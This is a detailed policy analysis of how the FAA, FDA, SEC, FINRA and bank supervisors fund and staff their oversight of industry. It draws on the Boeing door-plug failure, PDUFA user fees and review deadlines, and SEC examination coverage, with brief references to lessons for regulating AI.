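On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit, known as a door plug, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier. Workers at its factory had opened the plug to repair rivets, and a photograph taken after they closed it showed retaining bolts missing from three places.

A shortage of audits does not explain the failure. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the FAA had carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when its rules required only 54. The auditors objected mainly to how inspectors chose and followed up their work:

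- Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. Inspectors chose what to audit from their own experience and what was happening that day, and the FAA kept no full list of the processes they had covered.
- They rarely visited outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, so they missed tasks that Boeing did at other times.
- They classified only 3 of 107 problems with inspection and testing at the 737 factory as systemic. Boeing does not have to look for the root cause of a problem that the FAA calls isolated.
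- They did not know which suppliers Boeing used at every level. Nor did the FAA require them to review the first inspections of new parts, and only one of seven fuselage sections for the 787 had a complete one.

Boeing itself had disclosed 63 percent of the nearly 1,100 non-compliance cases opened in those three years. This could mean that the company reported problems honestly, or that the FAA was missing many of them. The FAA seems to have found more when it looked harder. At a U.S. Senate hearing after the accident, a senator cited news reports that the agency had identified 97 failures to meet FAA standards at Boeing and 21 at its supplier Spirit AeroSystems.

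Delegation of the final check can't explain the door plug failure either. The FAA had issued every 737 MAX airworthiness certificate itself since 2019, so an FAA employee must have signed the one for this aircraft. A final inspection comes too late to catch every mistake made during assembly. In its 2025 report on the accident, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and listed weak FAA surveillance and audit planning as a contributing factor.

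Five months before the blowout, FAA officials had asked to let Boeing issue the certificates again. One said that aircraft quality was steadily improving, but the Inspector General's office analysed that official's data and found that the average number of problems per 737 inspection had risen by nearly three since December 2020. The FAA could not produce any criteria for deciding when to return the authority to Boeing. The managers behind the request also didn't know about open investigations into pressure on members of Boeing's unit. The FAA had closed 14 of 34 allegations of such pressure, after an average of 335 days.

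More staff might have cleared those cases faster and covered the night shift. But the FAA had far exceeded its own audit target and still had little idea which parts of the factory were riskiest, a weakness that doesn't show up in a ratio of inspectors to factories.

### The case for delegation

The simplest argument for delegation is that it saves the FAA money. If Boeing's 1,000 unit members all worked full time on delegated tasks, replacing them with FAA employees at $241,000 each would cost about $241 million a year, or 13 percent of the Aviation Safety budget. The cost would probably be lower because many of them also do other work, but this estimate covers only Boeing, one of 72 authorized organizations.

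The FAA would find it harder to hire the staff than to fund them. New employees in its Aviation Safety organization are 46 years old on average because the jobs demand long experience, and the FAA competes for experienced people with the companies it oversees. Manufacturers' engineers also know their own designs well. Much of what they approve is routine, and delegating it lets FAA engineers concentrate on new or dangerous features. But this relies on the FAA identifying those features, and it didn't recognise that MCAS was dangerous.

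The FAA can delegate some safety work and keep the rest. When it returned the 737 MAX to service, it kept the findings of compliance with safety rules for itself, HSToday reported. It also took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates, which reduced the pressure on inspectors at the stage where FAA managers thought it was greatest. Boeing had been able to present an aircraft to its own unit members at any time, even just before a delivery deadline, but it had to schedule FAA inspections in advance.

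### Reforms since 2018

Congress has kept delegation and tried to make it safer. A 2018 law required the FAA to create a central office for the ODA programme. That office has reported directly to the head of aviation safety since 2021, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office* page.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 made larger changes. It let the FAA approve or reject new unit members, barred companies from interfering with unit members' work, and stopped the FAA from delegating certain decisions about critical systems until its own staff had checked the assumptions about how pilots would react. Manufacturers must now set up safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing hazards, and existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to do so.

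The law also created an expert panel, which interviewed more than 250 people and reported in February 2024. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* credits Boeing with reorganizing its unit so that managers had fewer chances to retaliate against members, although managers could still do so through salaries and furlough rankings. The panel made 53 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Boeing and the FAA had both lost experienced engineers around the time of the pandemic, according to Flying's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*.

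The FAA and Boeing have been slow to put the law into practice. The FAA issued temporary rules on interference in September 2022, but Boeing took more than nine months to put the required details into its manual. The FAA did not write the rules into its permanent ODA procedures until fiscal year 2025. Two of the 14 recommendations from the 2021 audit remain open, including one to update the rule on new technology in existing aircraft.

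The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, which also addressed staffing, required the FAA to improve how it assesses risk at factories, especially when they increase output. The agency has completed that update but is still testing a revised audit policy responding to the door-plug findings. In September 2025, it announced that Boeing could again issue some airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and 787, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks.

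The number of inspectors has fallen. The FAA hired 338 in fiscal year 2025 and lost 424. It planned to hire 351 inspectors and 90 engineers in 2026 and forecasts that it will have 4,888 inspectors and 810 engineers by 2035. Most of the hiring will only replace people who leave, since the FAA expects to lose an average of 292 inspectors and 66 engineers a year.

Little of this growth is meant for large-aircraft factories. The workforce plan forecasts 53 inspectors for them in 2026 and 2027, down from 57, while the number for other manufacturers rises from 194 to 249. This seems inconsistent with the agency's budget requests. AIN (2025) reported that the agency sought $9.7 million for 91 posts to oversee aircraft production and maintenance in its 2026 request. For 2027, it has requested 45 posts to oversee manufacturers and operators, and says it wants more inspectors on the factory floor at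 Boeing and Spirit.

### Passengers pay, and so does Boeing

Passengers and other users of aviation pay for most of the FAA's work through taxes on tickets, cargo and fuel. The money goes into the Airport and Airway Trust Fund, and Congress decides how much the FAA may spend. Under the 2027 request, the trust fund would supply $13.6 billion of the $14.2 billion operations budget, which covers both air traffic control and safety. General taxpayers would supply the remaining $600 million.

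User fees fund very little of the FAA's safety oversight. Of the $175 million collected in 2025, $161 million came from aircraft that crossed US-controlled airspace without taking off or landing in the US, and that money subsidizes flights to small communities. Fees for registering aircraft and drones and for certifying foreign repair stations came to about $14 million, less than 1 percent of the Aviation Safety budget. The FAA's list of fees includes no charge for certifying a US manufacturer's new design.

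European regulators charge the industry much more directly. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority gets most of its income from the airlines, airports and other businesses it regulates. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, charges companies to certify their products, while the EU budget helps pay for work such as writing rules.

Boeing pays for a large share of its own oversight in the United States through the wages of its unit members. This spending doesn't appear in the FAA's budget, so the agency looks cheaper than a regulator that charges fees and employs its own reviewers. Boeing also controls those wages, which the expert panel identified as a remaining route for retaliation. A fee could move the same spending to the FAA if Congress let the agency spend the money and the agency could find the engineers.

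## What do drug companies' fees pay for at the FDA, and what do they change?

Drug companies pay 77 percent of what the FDA spends on reviewing new prescription medicines. The reviewers still work for the FDA, unlike the employees Boeing pays to check its own aircraft. The arrangement dates from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992, under which companies pay fees and the FDA promises to meet review deadlines. Reviews now take less than half as long as they did before the law. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement came from the fees and whether the deadlines have let more unsafe drugs onto the market.

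### Separating drug review from the rest of the FDA

The drug review programme cost $1.76 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. That is about a quarter of the FDA's whole budget, which was $7.2 billion in 2024. Drug companies' fees paid for $1.36 billion of that cost, and taxpayers for the other $399 million.

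The programme covers new drugs and most biological products, including vaccines and gene therapies. Its staff advise companies during clinical trials, review applications to sell a product, assess later changes to it, and watch for harm once patients are taking it. They also inspect factories when a pending application requires it. Fees under this law can't pay for work on generic drugs, routine factory inspections or checks on advertising after a drug's launch. Dividing the $1.76 billion by the drug industry's total sales would therefore include generic manufacturers' sales but not the cost of regulating them.

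| Fiscal year | Total cost | Share from fees | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1.50 billion | 74% | 4,461 |
| 2022 | $1.48 billion | 76% | 4,582 |
| 2023 | $1.69 billion | 74% | 4,807 |
| 2024 | $1.77 billion | 78% | 5,001 |
| 2025 | $1.76 billion | 77% | 5,153 |

Staffing appears to have grown in 2025, even though the FDA laid people off that year. One reason is that the FTE count includes the months people worked before they left. Another is that the headquarters figure rose from 288 to 411. Most headquarters employees don't record which programme they work on, so the FDA estimates their number from spending. The FDA's main drug centre, whose staff do record their time, shrank by 41 FTEs.

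The programme costs about $341,000 per FTE, including rent, computing and contracts. The NRC's $499,000 is higher partly because it counts only mission-direct staff.

### How the fees work

Companies pay two kinds of fee. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page gives the amounts for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026:

- The application fee is $4,600,753 if approval requires clinical data on safety or effectiveness, and half that if it doesn't.
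- The programme fee is $416,857 a year for each approved product on the market. Each strength of a drug counts as a separate product, but a company pays no more than five of these fees per application.

A company that wins approval for a tablet in three strengths would pay $4.6 million once and about $1.25 million a year afterwards. Both fees are lower than in 2026, by 1.7 and 5.7 percent respectively, even though the base revenue used to set them rose by nearly 6 percent to $1.515 billion, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The fees also depend on how many companies the FDA expects to pay, and on adjustments for factors such as inflation, workload and its cash reserve.

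The FDA sets a revenue target using a formula in the law, then aims to raise 80 percent of it from programme fees and 20 percent from application fees. This keeps its income steady when few companies apply. In 2024, application fees were 25 percent below the estimate, but programme fees were 6 percent above theirs, so the total was almost exactly on target.

Many applicants pay nothing. In 2025 the FDA waived or excepted the equivalent of 51 full application fees and collected 68. Most of the exceptions were for rare-disease drugs, and ten were for small businesses submitting their first application.

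Companies accept the fees because they want faster reviews, which require more staff than Congress has been willing to fund, as AgencyIQ's *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs is in extreme* explains. They can't buy attention for a particular product, because the FDA pools the money and chooses whom to hire. The law also sets three conditions to stop Congress from using fees to replace taxpayers' money:

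- The FDA's total appropriation for salaries and expenses, excluding fees, must be at least its 1997 level adjusted for inflation. In 2025 it was $3.52 billion, against a floor of $1.59 billion.
- Congress must specify in an appropriations act how much the FDA may collect.
- The FDA must spend at least as much taxpayers' money on drug review as it did in 1997, again adjusted for inflation. In 2025 it spent $399.0 million, against a floor of $287.6 million.

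The FDA has to refund the fees if the general appropriation falls below its floor. But both floors rise only with inflation, and the drug programme has grown faster, so taxpayers could legally have paid as little as 16 percent of the programme's cost in 2025.

Before 2010, the FDA collected $78.9 million more in fees than its appropriations acts had specified. Because Congress must specify the amount, the FDA still holds the money and is unsure whether it can ever spend it.

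The Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the FDA had less to spend on its other activities because it had to keep its own spending on drug review above a set minimum. A legislature that sets a spending minimum only for the part of an agency that industry helps to fund may also leave less for the rest.

### Deadlines and the five-year negotiation

The FDA promises to decide on 90 percent of applications within set times. For a drug with a new active ingredient, or a new biological product, it has 60 days to check that the application is complete enough to review. It then has ten months for a standard review, or six for a priority review, which is for drugs that could significantly improve on existing treatment. For other new-drug applications, the ten or six months start on the day the application arrives.

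The FDA's decision is often a list of problems for the company to fix rather than an approval, and a new review period starts when the company resubmits. Of the applications it received in 2024, the agency had approved 76 percent of priority ones and 68 percent of standard ones in the first round of review, according to preliminary figures in the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*. It met all ten of its main review targets for that year's applications.

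The deadlines and the money both come from a negotiation that the FDA holds with industry every five years. The American Action Forum's *Primer* describes the steps. The FDA holds a public meeting, negotiates with drug companies' representatives, consults patient and consumer groups at least monthly, and publishes a draft "commitment letter" for comment. It then sends the letter to Congress, which must pass a new law for the FDA to keep charging fees.

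The fee agreement for 2023 to 2027 funded 352 new positions at the FDA. The agency had filled 275 of them by September 2025, but only 24 in the year to that date, down from 100 the year before. The fees also included money for four extra reviewers at the main drug centre to handle a growing workload, but the centre had hired only one.

### How much does one application cost?

Companies filed 157 original applications in fiscal year 2025. The programme's cost and staff average $11.2 million and 33 FTEs per application. The hours FDA staff record for reviewing an application amount to far less.

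| | Per application |
|---|---|
| Programme cost ($1,758.6 million ÷ 157) | $11.2 million |
| Programme staff (5,153 ÷ 157) | 33 FTEs |
| Review time, new active ingredient or biological product | 7,849 hours |
| Review time, other new-drug applications | 2,922 hours |

The hours are three-year averages. If they applied to all 157 applications, 75 of which were for new active ingredients or biological products, the total would be about 828,000 hours. The FDA counts 2,080 paid hours as one FTE, so this comes to about 400 FTEs, or 8 percent of the programme's staff. Using the NRC's figure of 1,481 mission hours per person a year, which allows for leave and training, the work would take about 560 people, or 11 percent.

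The rest of the staff handle a large volume of other work. In 2025 companies also submitted 280 requests to add new uses or make similar changes to approved drugs, and 3,454 requests to change how approved drugs are made. For 2024 submissions, the FDA counted 12,770 meetings, replies and notices with their own targets. Staff also review plans for clinical trials and monitor drugs already on sale, work that the review deadlines don't cover. The safety surveillance office alone accounts for 268 FTEs. Other staff write guidance, do research, or run the computer systems and buildings.

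At $341,000 per FTE, the 7,849 hours spent reviewing a new active ingredient cost about $1.3 million, much less than the $4.6 million application fee. A company that pays the full fee therefore also helps fund advice to other companies and the monitoring of older drugs. The review takes less than a tenth of the 85,000 hours implied by the NRC's fee cap for a new reactor without earlier approvals.

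A new regulator could use the 7,849 hours to estimate how many reviewers it needs for each application. The $11.2 million is closer to the cost of running a whole system, which includes advising companies before they apply and continuing to check the product afterwards.

### Did the fees make reviews faster?

In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The median approval time is now 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones. The Chamber, a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the fees, calls the change a "direct result" of the user-fee law. The Chamber compares an average with a median, but the drop is too large for that difference to explain much of it.

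Approval times were already falling before the fees began in 1992. Ernst Berndt and colleagues allowed for that trend in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA) on the FDA Approval Process* (2005) and attributed about two-thirds of the later reduction to the fee laws.

The FDA's staff grew when companies began paying fees, so it is hard to tell whether the extra staff or the fees themselves affected approval times. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and his colleagues tried to separate the two effects in *Approval Times for New Drugs: Does the Source of Funding for FDA Staff Matter?* (2003). They modelled how approval times varied with staff numbers and with the introduction of fees, and found that more staff led to faster approvals and that it made little difference who paid them. If they are right, Congress could have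 achieved much the same speed by using taxpayers' money to hire the extra staff.

Supporters of the fees reply that Congress didn't provide that money. The American Action Forum argues that annual appropriations had left the FDA with uneven staffing and unpredictable reviews, and that five years of assured income let it plan its hiring. The law also introduced deadlines at about the same time as the extra staff, so a statistical model may attribute some of the deadlines' effect to the staff. Carpenter's result is a good reason to doubt that industry money speeds up reviews more than other funding would, but it is weaker evidence that more staff without deadlines would have done as well.

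*FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018* (Jonathan Darrow and colleagues, 2020) found that the time between permission to begin human trials and final approval stayed at about eight years, even as reviews became much quicker.

### Did faster reviews make drugs less safe?

The Government Accountability Office's 2002 review found that the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons changed little, from 3.1 percent before the 1992 user-fee law to 3.5 percent after it. This is the simplest test of whether the law affected drug safety, but withdrawals are so rare that a few cases could account for the difference. The withdrawal rate also leaves out drugs that harmed patients but stayed on sale with stronger warnings.

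Carpenter and colleagues looked instead at the timing of decisions. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), they found that the FDA had begun to approve many drugs in the last weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the final two months had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a later "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. The estimates were very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8 for withdrawals.

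FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study's data contained errors, and disputed the link after correcting them. Carpenter's team revised its data and reported a weaker association. That association could also arise because reviewers take longest over drugs with worrying evidence, which would lead to more risky drugs being approved near the deadline even if the deadline did no harm.

In a larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines had cut short discussion late in the review. This makes it more plausible that the deadlines cause harm, though this study wasn't an experiment either. The current median approval times of 12 and 8 months match the FDA's deadlines for new active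 ingredients, so many decisions probably still come close to the deadline.

Even if deadlines let some harmful drugs through, patients might still gain overall from getting good drugs sooner. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated both effects in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008). They used sales data to estimate the value of earlier access, which they converted into a gain of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimated that patients lost at most 56,000 life-years to drugs that companies submitted under the fee laws and later withdrew for safety reasons. The lowest estimate of the benefit was two and a half times the highest estimate of the harm.

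This study's main weakness is how it measures benefit. Insurers pay for most prescriptions, and patients and doctors often can't tell how well a new drug works, so sales are a poor measure of its health benefits. The estimate of harm also leaves out injuries from drugs that stayed on the market. Mary Olson's *The Risk We Bear* (2008) found that drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious side effects, which suggests that these injuries matter. But doctors don't report side effects consistently, and heavily used drugs get more reports.

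Together, these studies make a reasonable case that faster reviews helped patients on balance, but that deadlines made some decisions worse. The deadlines would cause the same problem if taxpayers funded the FDA entirely. A legislature could charge fees to fund a regulator without adopting the FDA's deadlines.

### Do the fees make the FDA less independent?

The FDA has little financial reason to approve any particular drug. The company pays the application fee when it applies, and the FDA generally keeps the fee even if it rejects the drug. An approved drug brings in annual programme fees, but the FDA sets these to reach its overall revenue target, so an extra product mostly lowers the fees other companies pay.

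Companies have more influence when they negotiate the programme as a whole. The meeting log on the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 sessions with industry between 4 November 2025 and 8 January 2026, many of them in small groups on a single topic, and three with patient and consumer groups between 7 November and 9 January. According to the FDA's notes (2026) of an April 2026 meeting, the agency already had a proposed agreement to show consumer advocates when they said they were worried about transparency and wanted independent researchers to have access to data. The FDA (2026) confirmed in May that its negotiations with industry were over.

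This shows unequal access, but it doesn't prove that the FDA approves drugs it should reject. The negotiations cover deadlines, meetings and money, while separate law sets the standard of evidence for approval. Companies could still shape the agency gradually by agreeing to pay for the work they value and resisting other spending.

### The dispute over severance pay

The layoffs of 2025 tested how much control companies have over fees they have already paid. The programme's fee-funded payroll rose that year from $918 million to $972 million, and in February 2026 industry negotiators asked why. The FDA cited severance, payments for unused leave, hiring before the layoffs, and a 5.2 percent pay rise in 2024. Some former employees would continue to receive severance until July 2026, according to Eglovitch's *PDUFA VIII* (March 2026).

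Industry negotiators objected that the fees were for reviewing drugs and couldn't legally be used for severance. They had supported the FDA's plan for managing its reserves because they expected the money to pay for rehiring and any unused funds to return to companies. The FDA's minutes (2026) of a meeting on 24 February also record the agency's reply that the law required it to pay severance, and that it had used the same mix of fees and taxpayers' money that had paid the laid-off employees' salaries. It added that companies would gain overall, because the layoffs made lower fees possible. Industry answered that it had not asked for the layoffs.

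The FDA's argument shows that fees and spending floors can keep money available to a regulator, but they don't stop a government from dismissing the staff it was meant to pay.

The proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032, known as PDUFA VIII, is meant to address part of this problem. The FDA would set aside enough money to restore the programme's staff to their 2025 level, adjusted for the people it dismissed. It could use this money only for "hiring and retaining of staff" for drug review, according to a notice quoted in Eglovitch's *PDUFA VIII* (August 2026). This would stop the FDA from spending the reserved money on severance, but would not require it to hire anyone.

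The agreement would also reduce the base revenue used to calculate fees by a net $48.3 million, about 3 percent of the 2027 figure. Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) breaks this down into a cut of about $56.0 million for administrative savings and an increase of about $7.8 million for extra positions. The agreement would end two of the current fee additions that fund hiring, limit fee increases for workload and lower the maximum reserve. From 2030, the FDA could cut fees again if outside assessors found that the programme had become more efficient. Review deadlines for new drugs would stay the same.

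Other changes would use the fees to encourage companies to do more research in the United States. A company would get half off its application fee if its data included an early US trial that began after 1 October 2027, and only US-based firms could get the small-business waiver, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). At 2027 rates, the discount would be worth up to $2.3 million. Since the FDA sets its fees to reach an overall target, other applicants would probably make up the difference.

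### What happens if the law lapses in September 2027?

The FDA has to send the final proposal to Congress by 15 January 2027, and its power to collect the fees ends on 30 September 2027. The President signed the current law on the last day of the previous one, 30 September 2022.

After a lapse, the FDA could still approve drugs, and taxpayers' money would keep part of the programme running, but that money covered only 23 percent of the cost in 2025. The FDA could probably continue for a while on fees it had already collected. It ended fiscal year 2025 with $335 million available, enough for about eleven and a half weeks of fee-funded work. The Chamber of Commerce warns that a lapse would risk longer reviews and delays for patients. The FDA could start losing reviewers before the money ran out, since some would look for other jobs.

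## How many firms does each examiner cover at the SEC and the bank supervisors?

The SEC has about one examinations employee for every 17 investment advisers, and it expects to examine 9 percent of advisers in fiscal year 2026. At that rate, the average adviser would be examined once every eleven years. Bank supervisors assign a standing team of examiners to each of the largest banks. As at the FDA, industry fees cover the SEC's costs but haven't stopped its staff from shrinking.

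### Two figures for one budget

Bloomberg Law's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026) reports the SEC's budget request for fiscal year 2027 as $2.08 billion, while Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026) reports it as $1.9 billion.

The SEC's budget can correctly be given as either $1.908 billion or $2.078 billion. The first figure is the new money it asked Congress for, and the second is what it plans to spend, according to the budget tables in the White House's *Other Independent Agencies* (2026). The other $170 million comes from earlier years: $145 million in unspent balances and $25 million that the SEC expects to recover from past commitments.

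| | 2025 actual | 2026 estimate | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| New money | $2,189 million | $2,150 million | $1,908 million |
| Total spending | $2,202 million | $2,032 million | $2,078 million |
| Spending on enforcement | $694 million | $607 million | $634 million |
| Spending on examinations | $500 million | $470 million | $467 million |
| Staff (FTEs) | 4,542 | 4,024 | 4,177 |

Spending is the better numerator for a resource ratio because it measures what the agency uses in the year. Measured by spending, the "11 percent cut" is an increase of about 2 percent from 2026, though still a drop of 6 percent from 2025. Planned spending is about $497,000 per FTE, counting support staff, compared with $341,000 in the FDA's drug programme. The agency's pay and benefits alone average $343,000 per FTE.

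The SEC expected to finish 2026 with $587 million uncommitted. Some of this may be money Congress provided for office leases, but the total would fund the examinations division for 15 months. A lack of money therefore doesn't explain why the agency has fewer examiners.

### Who left in 2025

In fiscal year 2025, 871 people left the SEC, about 18 percent of its workforce, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). Of these, 430 accepted early retirement or a payment to leave, 169 left through the Deferred Resignation Program, and 272 left for other reasons. The SEC told the auditors that it hadn't dismissed anyone in response to the administration's orders. It had already frozen hiring at the start of fiscal year 2024, so it replaced few of the people who left.

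The examinations division lost 150 of its 1,079 employees, or 14 percent. The division that writes rules for investment advisers and funds lost 24 percent. The auditors also interviewed 61 employees, a sample too small to represent the whole agency, and 33 of them said that people with unique knowledge or specialist expertise had left.

As at the FDA, the FTE count was slow to reflect these losses. It fell only 8 percent in 2025, from 4,920 to 4,542. The 2025 count probably includes employees who accepted deferred resignation, whom the SEC put on paid leave by early April and kept on the payroll until 30 September. The 2026 estimate of 4,024 is 18 percent below the 2024 level.

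The SEC also lost about 27 percent of its contract personnel during 2025, according to its inspector general, quoted in *SEC Enforcement Trends for Investment Advisers* (Boujoukos, Gibson and colleagues, 2026).

### How long an adviser waits

Investment advisers manage money or give investment advice for a fee. The SEC's examiners check whether advisers charge clients correctly, disclose conflicts of interest and follow their own compliance policies. The latest coverage figures come from the agency's fiscal 2027 budget justification, as reported in Bureaucracy Times' *The SEC Published Its Priorities. The Budget Published the Odds* (2026). The 2024 staffing figure comes from the SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025).

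| Fiscal year | Examinations FTEs | Advisers per FTE | Share examined | Implied years between examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,135 | 13.6 | 14% | 7.1 |
| 2025 | 1,066 | 14.9 | 13% | 7.7 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 942 | 17.3 | 9% | 11.1 |
| 2027 (request) | 952 | 17.1 | 11% | 9.1 |

The number of advisers per FTE rose because the industry grew while the division shrank. The SEC counted more than 15,400 registered advisers in its 2025 budget justification, 15,900 in the next and 16,300 in the latest. The table uses the latest count for both 2026 and 2027. The last column is 100 divided by the percentage examined.

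Staff losses explain only part of the fall in 2026. If each FTE had covered as many advisers as in 2025, the SEC would have examined about 11 percent of them. Bureaucracy Times notes that the SEC doesn't explain the lower estimate in its justification. One likely reason is the government shutdown that closed most of the agency for the first six weeks of the fiscal year.

The ratio of 17 advisers per FTE understates examiners' workload. The 942 FTEs include managers and support staff, and the division is responsible for more than 34,000 registrants of all kinds, according to the SEC (2026). That is about 36 per FTE, though about 13,500 of the registrants are investment funds, and an examiner may be able to review a fund and its adviser together.

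Few advisers wait the average time for an examination, because the SEC chooses firms by risk. Boujoukos and colleagues, lawyers at Morgan Lewis, expect the largest advisers to keep getting regular attention because they hold so much of the public's money. If the SEC examined 11 percent of all advisers each year, always including the largest 5 percent, the others would wait nearly 16 years on average. The SEC offsets this a little by giving priority to firms it has never examined.

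The share of firms examined also doesn't measure how thorough the examinations were, since it includes narrow reviews and visits prompted by a tip. Boujoukos and colleagues expect more examinations by correspondence, in which staff never visit the firm, and point out that these count the same as a full on-site inspection. The SEC could therefore raise its coverage in 2027 by examining each firm less thoroughly.

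The SEC said in a June 2026 notice that its examinations had often led advisers to return money to clients they had overcharged. With fewer examinations, the SEC will probably catch fewer overcharges.

The SEC has had coverage this low before. In a January 2011 study, SEC staff reported that the agency had examined 9 percent of advisers in fiscal year 2010, or less than one examination per firm every eleven years. They gave Congress three options: let the SEC charge advisers a fee for examinations, create a self-regulatory organization for advisers, or let the existing self-regulatory organization for brokers examine advisers that were also brokers. Congress adopted none of them. Coverage recovered to about 15 percent, then fell again after the departures of 2025.

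### Section 31 fees

The SEC's money comes from a charge on sales of securities, under section 31 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Stock exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory organization pay the charge and recover it from brokers, who usually pass it on to customers. Until May 2025 the rate was $27.80 per million dollars of sales, or about 28 cents on a $10,000 sale of shares.

Once Congress has decided how much the SEC may spend, the SEC has to set a fee rate on securities sales that should raise that amount. If Congress approved $1.9 billion and investors were likely to sell $100 trillion of securities, the rate would be $19 per million dollars of sales. If trading doubled, the rate would fall to $9.50, and the SEC would have the same budget to oversee twice as much trading.

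Heavy trading in fiscal year 2025 brought in the whole year's appropriation early. The SEC cut the rate to zero on 14 May, according to chairman Paul Atkins's *Testimony Before the United States Senate Appropriations Subcommittee*. By then it had raised far more than it needed. The SEC collected $3.65 billion for the year and could not use $1.50 billion of it, according to the White House tables. Including surpluses from earlier years, it now holds $8.68 billion that it has no authority to spend, more than four times its annual budget.

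Section 31 fees therefore protect taxpayers more than the regulator. They tend to weaken one argument for cutting the SEC, since shrinking the agency doesn't reduce the federal deficit, but they give the SEC no more control over its size than general taxation would. For 2026, the SEC requested about $100 million more than it expected to need at its reduced staffing. It suggested that the extra money could help it absorb the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of public companies, if Congress merged the two.

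### Adding the brokers' own regulator

Regulators examine broker-dealers much more often than advisers. The SEC and self-regulatory organizations together examined 53 percent of broker-dealers in fiscal year 2025, or an average of one examination per firm every 1.9 years, and the SEC expects 45 percent in both 2026 and 2027. Most of the difference probably comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organization that nearly every broker-dealer serving the public has to join. FINRA examines each member at least once every four years, and riskier ones more often.

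FINRA writes rules for brokers, tests and registers their staff, monitors trading and punishes misconduct. Its members fund this work through charges based on their gross income, number of registered staff and trading, and through fees for registering employees. FINRA also collects fines, but its policy is not to use them for staff pay, which reduces its incentive to fine firms to raise money.

A board of governors runs FINRA and sets its budget, which doesn't depend on an appropriation from Congress. People from outside the securities industry hold more seats than people from inside it, though member firms elect some of the industry governors. FINRA's examiners are more independent than the unit members on Boeing's payroll because they work for FINRA, not the brokers they inspect.

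The SEC supervises FINRA mainly by reviewing its rules and fee changes, inspecting its work, and hearing appeals from brokers it has punished. The courts have started to insist on this supervision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably could not hold that power alone. A FINRA for AI would face the same legal limit, and a government agency would need funding to review its decisions.

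In the mid-2020s FINRA had roughly 4,000 employees and spent about $1.4 billion a year. Adding those employees to the staff in the SEC's 2027 request nearly doubles the total.

| | SEC alone | SEC and FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4,177 | about 8,200 |
| Annual spending | $2.1 billion | about $3.5 billion |
| Registrants per employee | 8 | about 4 |
| Advisers per examinations FTE | 17 | 17 |

The last row doesn't change because FINRA has no authority over investment advisers, except where the same firm is also a broker. An average for the whole securities industry, one employee for every four registrants, would hide the difference between brokers and advisers. FINRA has more than one employee for each of the roughly 3,300 brokers, while the SEC has one examinations FTE for every 17 advisers. The FINRA figure includes its technology, trading surveillance and arbitration staff, so the gap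 in examiners alone is smaller.

Other parts of securities oversight besides FINRA are also privately funded. Public companies and brokers pay for the PCAOB, whose budget needs the SEC's approval. The SEC approved $362.1 million for 2026, a 9.4 percent cut (Atkins 2026, *Testimony Before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*). The exchanges and FINRA also run the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks orders across US stock and options markets. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, the highest estimate of the database's running costs was about $55 million a year. The original 2025 budget included $249 million, before cuts of about $92 million. A regulator that has to monitor a fast-moving industry through its data may need a similarly expensive system, and in the SEC's case most of the cost doesn't appear in its own budget.

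### Examiners who stay at one bank

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve examine the largest US banks year-round rather than at intervals, with a dedicated team for each bank. Each team includes specialists in areas such as lending, trading and computer security. They meet managers, read internal reports and carry out a series of narrower examinations. The arrangement resembles the NRC's use of resident inspectors, but with many more people at each company.

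JPMorgan Chase, the biggest US bank, had about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 OCC staff stationed there in 2012, according to a New York Times report that year. The report followed the bank's disclosure of losses on derivatives trades in London, which eventually exceeded $6 billion. Both teams relied heavily on what the bank's managers chose to show them, and a Senate investigation later found that the bank had left information about the trades out of its reports to the OCC and that OCC staff had been slow to notice.

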